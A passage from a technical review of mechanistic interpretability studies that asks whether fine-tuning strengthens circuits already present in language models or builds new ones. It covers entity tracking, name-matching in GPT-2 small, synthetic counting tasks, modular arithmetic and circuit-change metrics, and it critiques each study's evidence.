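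The amplification claim depends mostly on whether the added heads compute anything new. The researchers conclude that they do the same things as the old ones, and the evidence for this is good for value fetchers but weaker for the whole circuit. The masks assigned a role to 59 of the 72 heads in Llama-7B (82%), but to only 89 of 175 in Goat-7B and 95 of 175 in FLoat-7B (just over half in each). A head that the mask left out may just be redundant, since the method favors small selections. However, the structure readers grew the most in proportion, from 5 heads to 39, and the researchers say that their function "continues to remain a mystery". I read the 175-head result as growth around a surviving circuit, with no sign of a new mechanism, though much of the growth is unexplained.

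### What the choice of task and training left out

Without operations, the task is much easier than its name suggests. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* treats cases where no operation affects the box as trivial, because copying from the initial description gives the right answer. A circuit that finds an object by its place in the list can solve these prompts, but it would fail if an operation moved the object to another box, unless something else updated the position.

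The training was also unlikely to produce a new mechanism for this task. Neither arithmetic model practised tracking boxes, so training didn't directly reward a better way of doing it. Any improvement had to be a side effect of learning arithmetic, and a side effect is more likely to come through mechanisms the two tasks share. That makes the 16-point gain interesting, but it differs from a gain produced by training a model on the skill being tested.

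Prakash and colleagues wanted to know how information moves between tokens, so they searched only attention heads and left every MLP layer running in every test. When they ran the original 72 heads in FLoat-7B, they also ran MLP layers that arithmetic training could have changed, so the experiment could not have detected a new computation in those layers.

It could also have missed some attention heads. Disabling all 40 value fetchers in Llama-7B reduced the full model's accuracy to 0.19, close to chance, but disabling all 68 in FLoat-7B left that model's accuracy at 0.51. Heads outside the 175 can evidently perform much of the task when the main ones are missing. The researchers suggest these are further value fetchers or backup heads but did not establish which.

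"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" notes that it covers only "a single task and three fine-tuned models", and that only more tasks and models could show whether its result is typical. Its ethics statement makes a bolder claim, that responsible training of base models could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviours. That would require the result to hold far beyond entity tracking.

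### Name-matching in GPT-2 small

Chhabra and colleagues removed one of these limitations by training directly on the task they tested. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 name-matching sentences for 1 to 100 epochs (passes through the data). Wang and colleagues had already traced the base model's circuit for this task to 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name into the answer. Negative name movers work against the copying, and backup name movers take over if the main ones fail.

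Before fine-tuning, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names was about 3.55. The table shows how it grew and how much of it came from heads outside the original circuit. The last column divides that contribution by the score of the fine-tuned circuit.

| Epochs | Full model | Fine-tuned circuit | Contribution of added heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
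| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2% |

The circuit kept gaining heads throughout, but the new heads mattered less and less. By the end, the original circuit running in the fine-tuned model accounted for nearly all of the score. This is unusually clear evidence of amplification in the simplest sense.

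Changes in individual heads are consistent with this. A leading name mover attended less to the wrong name and wrote the right one more strongly. One backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the score rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three epochs. The negative name movers, which lower the score, also got stronger, so training seems to have amplified the whole circuit.

The study also includes versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned in other ways, which serve as a rough control. A version trained on Wikipedia text scored 3.46, about the same as the base model, and one trained to follow instructions scored 5.39. Yet the circuit found in the Wikipedia version was as large as the one after one epoch of training on name-matching, at 1.92% of the model by the paper's measure. Circuit size at that stage is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has learned the task.

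### How little was left to learn

In their study of arithmetic, Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of around 98% for name-matching, but the figure depends on how answers are scored. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% on a stricter test, in which the model has to produce the right name itself. But most of the failures on that test, 42 of 61, came from the 45 sentences in which the object was "the keys".

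If the skill is choosing between two names, fine-tuning could improve accuracy by less than one percentage point, and most of the training made the model more confident in a choice it already got right. A logit difference of 3.55 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The odds rose to about 100,000 to 1 after three epochs and over 400 billion to 1 after 100 epochs.

An experiment like this can show whether training preserves a working circuit, which heads it strengthens, and whether long training replaces the circuit with something else. In GPT-2 small, even 100 epochs of training didn't replace it. The experiment can't show how a model with no name-matching circuit would learn the task.

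Chhabra and colleagues checked the MLP layers and found that none except the first contributed significantly, before or after fine-tuning. But checking layers separately can miss a change spread across several. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small could still do the task with any one later MLP layer removed, but not with all of them removed at once.

In a more demanding test, the researchers trained GPT-2 small on sentences corrupted to end with the wrong, repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The base model almost never assigns that name the higher probability, so it started with close to zero accuracy on the new task. After five epochs, the logit difference had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, the negative name movers had also reversed, and the heads that used to steer attention away from the repeated name had lost most of their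 influence. A few other heads joined the circuit, but they duplicated what the altered heads were doing. Retraining on correct sentences restored a circuit much like the original.

Fine-tuning took the model from almost never giving the trained answer to giving it reliably, and it did so by redirecting existing attention heads. This counts against the idea that low base accuracy is enough to produce a new mechanism. But the base model had already learned to copy names and detect repeated ones during pretraining, so the new task only required combining these abilities differently.

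The researchers found a similar pattern on a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. They list testing only one architecture and two tasks as a limitation.

### What later work changed

Both studies used models that are now old and small, and later research has changed how to interpret their results. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that the mechanisms for updating an entity's state had gone unexplored outside toy models, and it analyses operations that put objects into boxes and remove them. The circuit that Prakash and colleagues found is better described as one that looks up a fixed association, so its survival is little evidence of how fine-tuning affects the state updating that the original box test was meant to measure.

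Earlier work with the box test suggested that entity tracking required at least seven billion parameters and extensive training on code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses naturalistic stories and finds the ability in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Llama-7B's 66% on the box test may therefore understate how well it could track entities, because the test's abstract format made the task harder. If so, it is even clearer that the original case for the amplification claim involves a skill the model had already learned in pretraining.

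## Synthetic tasks whose pretraining frequency was set by the experimenters

The researchers who studied Llama-7B and GPT-2 small had no control over those models' pretraining data. In their main experiment, Jain and colleagues varied how often a skill appeared in a small model's pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model on that skill. Models that already had the skill mostly kept using it. When the skill had been very rare in pretraining, the result depended on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and on whether the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut.

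Setting the pretraining frequency makes the experiments less realistic, because the models are tiny and most of the tasks are no harder than counting letters. The researchers used three kinds of base model.

| Base model | Size | Source of its skills | Main fine-tuning task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Three layers, one attention head in each | A program translated directly into weights | Count a different letter |
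| Grammar-trained | About 3 million parameters, six layers | Five tasks on artificial strings, at chosen frequencies | Count the letter b |
| Story-writing | 91 million parameters, 12 layers | Children's stories with labelled features | Stop writing plot twists |

The compiled models come from Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into a working transformer. The second kind was trained on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by repeatedly replacing one symbol with others. The third was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

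### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues split each input $x$ into an instruction $x_i$, such as "count a", and the data $x_d$ that the instruction applies to, such as a string of letters. Let $f_C(x_d)$ be the right answer for capability $C$, here the number of a's. A model $M$ possesses the capability if, for every input with that instruction, there is some layer $\ell$ at which a linear readout gives the right answer:

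$$\mathrm{Read}_\ell(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).$$

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. A model counts as having a capability if a linear readout can recover the answer at some layer, even if the capability never affects the model's output. Under this definition, a capability can more easily count as surviving fine-tuning than under one based on behaviour.

The researchers then suppose that fine-tuning adds a function $g$ that acts on the capability's output, so the model answers $g(f_C(x_d))$. The capability is relevant to the new task if some $g$ gives the right answer on all the fine-tuning examples. It is strongly relevant if the same $g$ also works on the rest of the task, and weakly relevant if it works only on examples like those in the fine-tuning data.

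In the letter-counting shortcut described earlier, the capability is only weakly relevant. If every fine-tuning string has one more b than a, a model that counts a's can get the number of b's by applying $g(n) = n + 1$. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper when it builds on a weakly relevant capability and they can trace it to a few components, often in the later half of the model.

The definitions have no term for a task to which nothing in the base model is relevant. If the numbers of a's and b's are unrelated, the second can't be computed from the first, so counting a's is not even weakly relevant to counting b's. The researchers nevertheless describe every model that rarely practised counting b's as having a weakly relevant capability, including in some of the cases that matter most for the amplification claim.

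### Counting b after little or much practice

Each prompt for the grammar-trained models gave a task, a letter and a string of 250 letters. In the counting task, the model had to count how often that letter occurred in the last 40 positions. During pretraining, the letter to count was b in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of counting examples, and usually a in the rest. Counting was one of five equally common tasks, so at the lowest setting about one pretraining example in 5,000 required counting b's. The model still saw b often, because the letter appeared throughout the strings.

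After 200,000 pretraining steps, the model with the least practice counted b correctly 27.1% of the time, and the other two scored 99.9%. The lowest-scoring model probably had some skill, because counting the wrong letter seems to give the right answer less often, roughly 10% of the time. That estimate comes from models that later learned to count only b and were then asked to count a.

Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for 10,000 steps on counting b. They planted a cue in 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the training strings by making the number of b's one more than the number of a's. Their main comparisons use two learning rates, and the appendix gives results for three, from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$. The maximum rate in pretraining was $10^{-3}$. The table shows accuracy on test strings without the cue for the two lower fine-tuning rates.

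| Share of counting practice on b | Base accuracy | Learning rate | No cue in training | Cue in 80% | Cue in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.1% | $10^{-5}$ | 99.8% | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 27.1% | $10^{-6}$ | 51.8% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 99.9% | $10^{-5}$ | 99.9% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 99.9% | $10^{-6}$ | 99.5% | 99.3% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 99.9% | $10^{-5}$ | 100.0% | 100.0% | 19.6% |
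| 30% | 99.9% | $10^{-6}$ | 99.8% | 99.9% | 73.9% |

With 10% or 30% practice, the models ignored an imperfect cue and kept counting b. With 0.1% practice and the lowest learning rate, a cue in 80% of the strings was enough to produce the shortcut. That model scored 99.7% on test strings with the cue and 8.9% on strings without it.

But the model with little practice could also learn the real task. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with no cue, its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 99.8%. At $10^{-4}$, it reached 99.8% even with the cue in 80% of the strings. Jain and colleagues say that in such cases the model learned to count b during fine-tuning. Results from the lowest learning rate alone would have suggested that fine-tuning could barely teach the skill.

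The last column suggests that an existing skill does not always protect a model from shortcuts. When every training string had the cue, even models that had counted b almost perfectly came to rely on the cue, although counting b would have fitted the training data just as well. Accuracy on strings without the cue fell from 99.9% to as low as 3.6%. More practice in pretraining slowed this change but did not prevent it.

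The length of pretraining also mattered. With 10% practice on b, base accuracy was 99.9% after 200,000 steps but only 15.8% after 50,000. The model with 0.1% practice and 200,000 steps scored higher than the 50,000-step model, at 27.1%, although it had practised counting b only about a twenty-fifth as often. Frequency alone therefore doesn't determine skill. After fine-tuning at the lowest rate without a cue, the two weaker models reached similar accuracies of 56.8% and 51.8%.

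Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with a different task, finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence. With 0.1% of pretraining on b, base accuracy was 9.3%. Fine-tuning without a cue raised it to 99.7% at the highest learning rate but only 23.3% at the lowest.

### Whether the original skill survived

Fine-tuning on b often made the models worse at counting a. At a rate of $10^{-5}$ with no cue, accuracy on a fell from 100% to 10.2% in the model with little practice on b. It fell only to 85.3% with 10% practice and to 97.5% with 30% practice. The researchers used three tests to check whether a model that no longer counted a had lost the capability or just stopped using it.

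In the first, they pruned neurons by setting rows of a weight matrix to zero, using gradients to choose the neurons whose removal should most improve counting a. In models that had little practice on b and had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, while accuracy on b fell. This is consistent with a small wrapper over an intact skill. The result was more extreme in the compiled models, where removing a single weight after training with the cue raised accuracy on a by more than 60 percentage points.

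For the second test, the researchers trained linear probes on each layer's output to recover the number of a's. In most fine-tuned models, the probes did this about as well as in the base model. They did worse when the model had little practice on b and was fine-tuned at the larger of the two learning rates, especially when fewer training strings had the cue. Fine-tuning taught the model to count b properly in those same conditions, so the evidence that the old computation survived is weakest where the model had the most to learn.

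In the third test, reverse fine-tuning, the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on its original task. They took a return of accuracy within a few steps as a sign that the capability had survived. For models that had trained on counting b, relearning to count a often took 100 to 1,000 steps, while models with little training on b took about 3,000. For comparison, a model pretrained on counting b but never trained to count a took 4,500 steps, and learned only at the larger learning rate.

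The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, but the comparison model could already count another letter, so it probably had much of the necessary machinery. A model without that machinery might have taken longer. Prior skill also speeds up training in the theoretical model of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), where training converges exponentially faster as initial proficiency rises.

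Relearning speed is only indirect evidence about whether the circuit survived, because it measures how useful the remaining weights are for the old task. In a more direct test, Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three tokens that all meant "count", two of which they used only with the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b using the third token. Afterwards the model could no longer count a when prompted with the third token, but it still did so perfectly with either of the others, provided pretraining had included enough examples of counting b. Fine-tuning had changed when the model used its ability to count a, without removing that ability.

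### Skills with a pretraining frequency of zero

No grammar-trained model was fine-tuned on a skill whose pretraining frequency was exactly zero. In some versions of the pretraining data, c had zero probability of being the letter to count, but the researchers never fine-tuned a model to count c. The paper's closest tests of an absent skill use the other two kinds of model.

The compiled counting model contained only a program for counting *a*. It was not pretrained, so it had no earlier exposure to counting *b*. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it on strings without a cue, the result again depended heavily on the learning rate.

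| Learning rate | Accuracy on b | Attention after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 27.2% | Still on a, with little on b |
| $10^{-2}$ | 98.8% | On both a and b |
| $10^{-1}$ | 100.0% | Original pattern disrupted |

At $10^{-2}$, the model learned to attend to b while keeping its old attention to a, and a little further training restored its ability to count a. The model seems to have gained a way of detecting b, which could feed the existing counting steps. At $10^{-1}$, the ability to count a did not come back. Jain and colleagues describe this as learning the task through "a different capability", which is the clearest exception to the amplification claim in their paper.

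A second compiled model shows why the learning rate matters. Its first layer sorts letters and its last layer reads out the letter at a given rank, so fine-tuning it to find a different rank requires changing only the last step. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the sorting survived and the model reached 91.1% accuracy. Training damaged the sorting at both $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$. Accuracy was only 28.5% at $10^{-3}$ but 99.3% at $10^{-1}$, which suggests that at the higher rate the model had found another way to do the task. Compiled models have very sparse weights and no pretraining rate to compare with, so we can't tell from these results which rates would have the same effect in a language model.

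The story-writing models come closer to ordinary language use. The researchers took models that could write twists and fine-tuned them to stop, using three methods. The simplest removed all twist stories from the training data. The second also paired the instruction to write a twist with stories that had none, and the third replaced the foreshadowing instruction with the twist instruction. They then trained each model on twist stories again, and did the same with a control model whose pretraining data had contained no twists. The table shows the share of generated stories that a classifier judged to have a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher rate.

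| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Twist stories removed | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Removed, twist instruction on other stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Removed, twist instruction replacing foreshadowing | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |

The third row gives the fairest comparison with the control, because both models started at 12%. The model that had once been able to write twists was ahead after 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. The percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories, which would give a standard error of about 12 points near 50%. The classifier was also wrong about 8% of the time. The training loss is a less noisy measure. In the models that had seen twists, it fell within 30 to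 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

The control is the paper's most useful model for studying how a model learns skills absent from pretraining, but the researchers used it only as a baseline. They probed it before it learned to write twists and did not examine how it wrote them afterwards. It may have developed a new mechanism or combined abilities it already had, such as introducing a character and changing the course of events. Later reinforcement learning studies also withhold skills from pretraining.

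The abstracts of the paper and of an earlier version, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, both say that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". The full paper's list of findings is more careful, saying that the model learns a minimally changed version of a capability "when a relevant pretraining capability is present". The experiments support this conditional claim well for small models at low learning rates, but give little reason to extend it to tasks where no such capability exists.

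### From addition to subtraction

A relevant circuit can still be of little help. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31, then fine-tuned them on other operations. The networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and are not transformers, but researchers understand how such networks do addition. The initial training data contained only this operation.

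The network represents each number as an angle on a circle, at several frequencies, and adds the angles. For one frequency $\omega$, addition and subtraction need nearly the same ingredients:

$$\cos(\omega(a \pm b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) \mp \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

Ordinary training produced a concentrated circuit that left about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer nearly unused. When the researchers instead gave every neuron a gradient of the same size, the networks formed a distributed circuit that used almost all 256. Both kinds of network added numbers by the same method.

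A network trained on subtraction from scratch took 1,410 epochs on average to reach 90% test accuracy. Starting from the concentrated addition circuit reduced this to 640 epochs, but starting from the distributed one took 1,540, so prior training on addition gave no advantage in that case. A second experiment, with five runs per condition, covered more tasks and tested the effect of removing the nearly unused neurons.

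| New task | From scratch | Concentrated circuit | Concentrated, unused neurons removed | Distributed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b + 7$ | 1,356 | 204 | 204 | 224 |
| $a - b$ | 1,300 | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 |
| $a \times b$ | 1,148 | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 |

The first task keeps the result of addition and changes only how the network maps it to an answer. Both circuits made this task much faster to learn, as expected if fine-tuning amplifies existing circuits. Subtraction requires combining the same parts in new ways. On that task, removing the unused neurons from the concentrated network eliminated about two thirds of its lead over the distributed one. Much of the lead therefore came from spare neurons that fine-tuning could use, which looks more like adding components than strengthening old ones.

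Multiplication does not use the same frequencies as addition. The networks still learned it, but pretraining on addition made them slower to do so. Lacking a useful circuit delayed them, and the existing circuit may have interfered.

Sager and colleagues measured how long the networks took to learn subtraction but checked the method of computation only for addition, so they can't say exactly what the subtraction circuits contained. Even so, checking only whether the base model had a relevant circuit would not have distinguished the two addition networks, although one learned subtraction more than twice as fast.

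### The order of pretraining

The order in which a model learns its skills can also determine what fine-tuning can change. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. Each prompt contained four strings of five symbols, with each string followed by its first symbol in one task and its last symbol in the other. The model had to work out the rule and apply it to a fifth string.

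In the balanced curriculum, the two tasks were equally common throughout. The imbalanced curriculum began with 90% copy-last prompts and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new prompts, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one. The researchers then fine-tuned only the successful networks, training each to refuse one task and continue doing the other.

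After balanced pretraining, the models also refused many prompts from the task they were supposed to keep, especially early in fine-tuning, but they rarely did so after imbalanced pretraining. To find out why, the researchers disabled the models' second-layer attention before refusal training.

| Curriculum | Copy-first accuracy without second-layer attention | Copy-last accuracy without second-layer attention |
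|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

In the balanced models, both tasks depended on the same attention layer. In the imbalanced models, copy-first depended on that layer, while copy-last could run mainly through the second layer's MLP. Activation patching gave the same result, although the two pathways partly overlapped. It also showed that after fine-tuning, refusals depended on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks.

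This supports the amplification claim for a behaviour that redirects existing skills, since every model could already do both copying tasks. It also shows that base accuracy can hide a difference that matters in fine-tuning, because two models could both do the tasks well but have circuits that fine-tuning could separate in only one of them.

The copying experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. A gradual change from 90% to 50% copy-last prompts averages about 70%, so the curricula also differed in how often each task appeared. A second experiment kept total exposure nearly equal. The models learned to write short profiles of people, in which rules linked certain features, such as the name Bob and the job of builder. In the balanced curriculum, 40% of profiles broke the rules throughout pretraining, while in the imbalanced one the share rose from 5% to 80%.

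Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned both groups only on profiles that followed the rules. When the models wrote freely, both groups almost stopped breaking the rules. On prompts designed to trigger a particular rule, the models from the imbalanced curriculum were less likely to break it, and they relied more on attention in the first layer to connect the name with the job. The researchers say it is unclear to what extent these effects occur in larger models, which have to learn many tasks at once.

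## Arithmetic and other tasks the base model does badly

Jain and colleagues built their own pretraining data, which limited them to very small models. Wang and colleagues instead used ordinary pretrained models and mathematical tasks on which the models scored poorly. They objected to using tasks that models had already mastered, and pointed out that some earlier studies fine-tuned on general data instead of data for the task. Fine-tuning on tasks with low base accuracy changed many of the connections in the circuit, and they concluded that it had formed new circuits.

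Later studies also found that circuits change more when a model starts out worse at a task. But their measures count every kind of change, including simple strengthening of existing circuits, and pretraining probably covered most of the tasks.

### Five mathematical tasks

The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B, the smallest of the three models. The last column is for training all the weights. LoRA did about as well at its highest setting. The addition and subtraction figures are for numbers up to 300.

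| Task | Example | Examples in dataset | Base accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 61 − 45 = | 5,000 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| Multiplication and division | 26 × 15 = | 2,000 | 39.8% | 95.8% |
| Number sequences | 26, 66, 106, 146, | 5,000 | 15.7% | 91.5% |
| Least common multiple | LCM(200, 400) = | 2,500 | 18.8% | 91.4% |
| Linear functions | y = 5x + 201 for x = 1, 2, 3, 4: 206, 211, 216, | 5,000 | 32.0% | 100.0% |

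The tasks are less varied than their names suggest. In the linear function example, the model can ignore the formula and keep adding five, which takes the same skill as continuing a number sequence.

Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and used the rest to find circuits and measure accuracy. They tracked Pythia-1.4B on all five tasks, and GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. At each checkpoint they scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%, rather than the 1–2% kept in earlier work, because their tasks were harder and their models bigger.

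The circuits had a faithfulness above 80% on most tasks, both before and during training. The lowest figure they report for the five main tasks is 77.5%, for addition and subtraction in the base model. However, they calculate faithfulness as

$$1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)},$$

where $F(M)$ is the performance of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit. Unlike the formula of Hanna and colleagues, this one does not subtract the score on corrupted prompts. If a model scored 10 on clean prompts and 8 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scored 8 would have a faithfulness of 80% by this formula and zero by the other. The high figures are therefore weaker evidence than they appear that the base model had a working circuit for arithmetic.

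To measure how much a circuit changed, the researchers averaged the number of changes from one checkpoint to the next and divided by the circuit's original size:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n N}.$$

Here $c_1$ is the number of nodes that enter or leave the circuit in the first interval between checkpoints, $c_2$ is the number in the second, and so on for all $n$ intervals. $N$ is the number of nodes in the first circuit. If a circuit starts with 100 nodes, and 10, 6 and 2 of them change over three intervals, the rate is 18/300, or 6%. The same formula works for edges.

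By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Edges still had a higher change rate than nodes with full fine-tuning and with two alternatives to LoRA. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, the new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. Both rates fell as accuracy levelled off. OPT-6.7B had the highest rates of the three models, but the models come from different families, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

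### What the edge changes can show

A circuit with different edges is a new circuit as a graph, but it may not carry out a new computation. Wang and colleagues did not examine what the changed edges do.

Some of the gap between edge and node change rates follows from how the method defines a circuit. A node normally stays in as long as any of its edges does. In GPT-2 small, 5% of the edges would be about 1,600 edges among at most 158 nodes, so the average node would have about 20 edges and could lose 19 of them and still count as unchanged. Larger models have more edges per node, which makes the effect stronger. Even random changes to the edge list would therefore produce a higher change rate for edges than for nodes.

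The change rate also counts both edges that leave the circuit and edges that enter it. An edge scoring close to the 5% cut-off might drop out at one checkpoint and return at the next. That would count as two changes, although the circuit would be the same as before.

The study has no baseline for this kind of noise, so it is unknown whether the observed changes exceed it. The researchers did not track the circuit of a model that was learning something unrelated, or compare circuits from repeated samples of prompts at the same checkpoint. They measured how the edges changed when they altered 10% to 90% of the prompts, which could have served as a rough baseline, but they used these measurements only to compare the models with one that had random weights.

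The corrupted prompts also limit the results, because for addition and subtraction they change only the operation. A component that processes the numbers the same way for both operations gives the same output on both prompts, so EAP-IG scores it at zero. The circuit may therefore omit part of the arithmetic, and the study would miss any change there.

The best evidence that the edge changes are more than noise is CircuitLoRA, a training method that uses them. It finds the five layers whose edges changed most during an earlier round of fine-tuning, then trains the base model again with more adjustable weights in those layers. The researchers compared it with a version that chose five layers at random, averaging each result over five runs. On number sequences, CircuitLoRA reached 92.2% and the random version 81.7%. The gap was smaller on addition and subtraction up to 300 (82.7% and 77.5%)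 and smallest on multiplication and division (96.0% and 95.5%).

So the layers where edges changed were better places to train, at least on some tasks. The comparison may not be entirely fair, since the appendix lists separate learning rates for the chosen layers in CircuitLoRA but none for the random version. The comparison also doesn't show whether those layers learned a new computation or improved an old one.

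### Poorly learned or never learned

Pythia-1.4B's scores suggest that it had partly learned arithmetic before fine-tuning. It answered 46.9% of addition and subtraction problems correctly when the numbers went up to 100, 24.9% when they went up to 200, and 9.9% when they went up to 500. Guessing would almost never produce the right number. One would expect this steady decline if the model had learned the skill for small numbers and could not extend it reliably to larger ones.

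Wang and colleagues did not check what the pretraining data contained. Pythia-1.4B was pretrained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes many machine-generated mathematics problems, so its pretraining almost certainly included arithmetic.

Their two-step problems, such as (61 − 45) × 45, come closer to testing a skill the base model lacks. Pythia-1.4B solved only 0.9% of these before fine-tuning and about 60–65% after ordinary LoRA training. The researchers merged the circuits for the two separate steps and compared the result with the circuit for the combined task. The two shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges. The addition and subtraction circuit shared 51 with the multiplication and division circuit, so about that many may be common to any arithmetic task.

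The merged circuit also helped in choosing which layers to train. CircuitLoRA reached 65.5% with it, compared with 67.2% with the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% with random layers. Both results suggest that the two-step skill used some of the same parts of the model as single steps. A base accuracy of almost zero is therefore compatible with extensive reuse, as it was when Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to give the wrong name.

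### Starting accuracy and circuit distance

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, measured circuit change across a wider range of starting accuracies. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B for ten epochs and used 15 datasets across their experiments, including ones for arithmetic, name-matching, sentiment and factual recall. In most runs, they simultaneously trained the model on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, to preserve its other abilities.

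Their circuits are more fine-grained than those of Wang and colleagues, because each node is one weight matrix within an attention head or MLP. They define circuit distance as

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i,j} \left| I_{ij}^{\text{tuned}} - I_{ij}^{\text{base}} \right|,$$

where $I_{ij}$ is how much the output changes when they patch the edge from component $i$ to component $j$. They then rescale the total so that they can compare tasks. They also measure circuit stability, which is how closely the ranking of edges from one random fifth of the data agrees with the ranking from another.

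Chen and colleagues interpret a large distance as migration of the mechanism to other components, but strengthening the same components also produces one. Suppose three edges have effects of 1, 2 and 3. If fine-tuning doubles all of them, the distance is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If it swaps the first and third instead, the distance is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. A circuit that only doubled in strength would seem to have moved further than one that was partly reorganised.

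One experiment compared three tasks on which Mistral-7B scored above 70% before fine-tuning with three on which it scored below 40%. A second run of the first group used only examples that the model already answered correctly, 500 per task. The distances in the table are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Starting accuracy | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Distance, attention | Distance, MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
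| Above 70% | Choosing "he" or "she" | +3.4 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Above 70% | Sentiment | +22.5 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Above 70% | Resolving an ambiguous reference | +14.8 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| 100% | Choosing "he" or "she" | −2.7 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 100% | Sentiment | −6.9 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 100% | Resolving an ambiguous reference | −5.9 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Below 40% | Boolean logic | +39.5 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Below 40% | Arithmetic | +32.6 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
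| Below 40% | Grammatical agreement | +29.7 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

Attention moved further on every task with low starting accuracy than on any task with high starting accuracy, and the average distance was about two thirds larger (1.64 compared with 0.98). The difference for MLPs was smaller, and the two groups of tasks overlapped. This is the most direct evidence that studying only tasks the model already does well would understate how much circuits change.

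The rows that start at 100% give a rough noise baseline, although Chen and colleagues present them as evidence that circuits always change. The model had nothing to gain on these examples, and its accuracy on them fell, but their attention circuits still moved about 60% as far as those for the low-accuracy tasks. More than half of the change in a low-accuracy task's circuit might therefore have nothing to do with learning that task. Training on OpenBookQA could explain some of that movement, but probably not most of it. In a separate experiment on repeating an earlier sequence, the attention distance was 1.43 when the model trained on no other task and rose only to 1.85 when it trained on ten others.

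Sampling noise may also explain some of the extra distance. The average stability of the attention circuits was 0.49 for the low-accuracy tasks and 0.77 for the high-accuracy tasks. Since two samples of the same data gave less consistent circuits on the low-accuracy tasks, comparing circuits before and after training would also tend to show a larger difference on those tasks.

The two groups of tasks differ in more than base accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved attention circuits by 1.54 to 1.65 on tasks requiring a procedure, such as reversing a list, and by 1.15 to 1.20 on tasks requiring factual recall. Performance also improved more on the procedural tasks. Arithmetic and Boolean logic are procedural, so their circuits may have moved far because of the type of task, the size of the improvement or the low starting accuracy.

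The low scores also do not establish that the model lacked the skills. The Boolean task has only two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%, yet the model scored below 40%. It may have favoured one answer or given some other response. In the agreement task, the model has to supply the last word of sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves", which tests basic English grammar. A model of this size has almost certainly learned that from pretraining, but "themselves" is only one of many natural ways to continue the sentence. This task had the largest attention distance, so the biggest change in the experiment probably occurred in a skill that the base model already had.

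### Training only the base model's circuit

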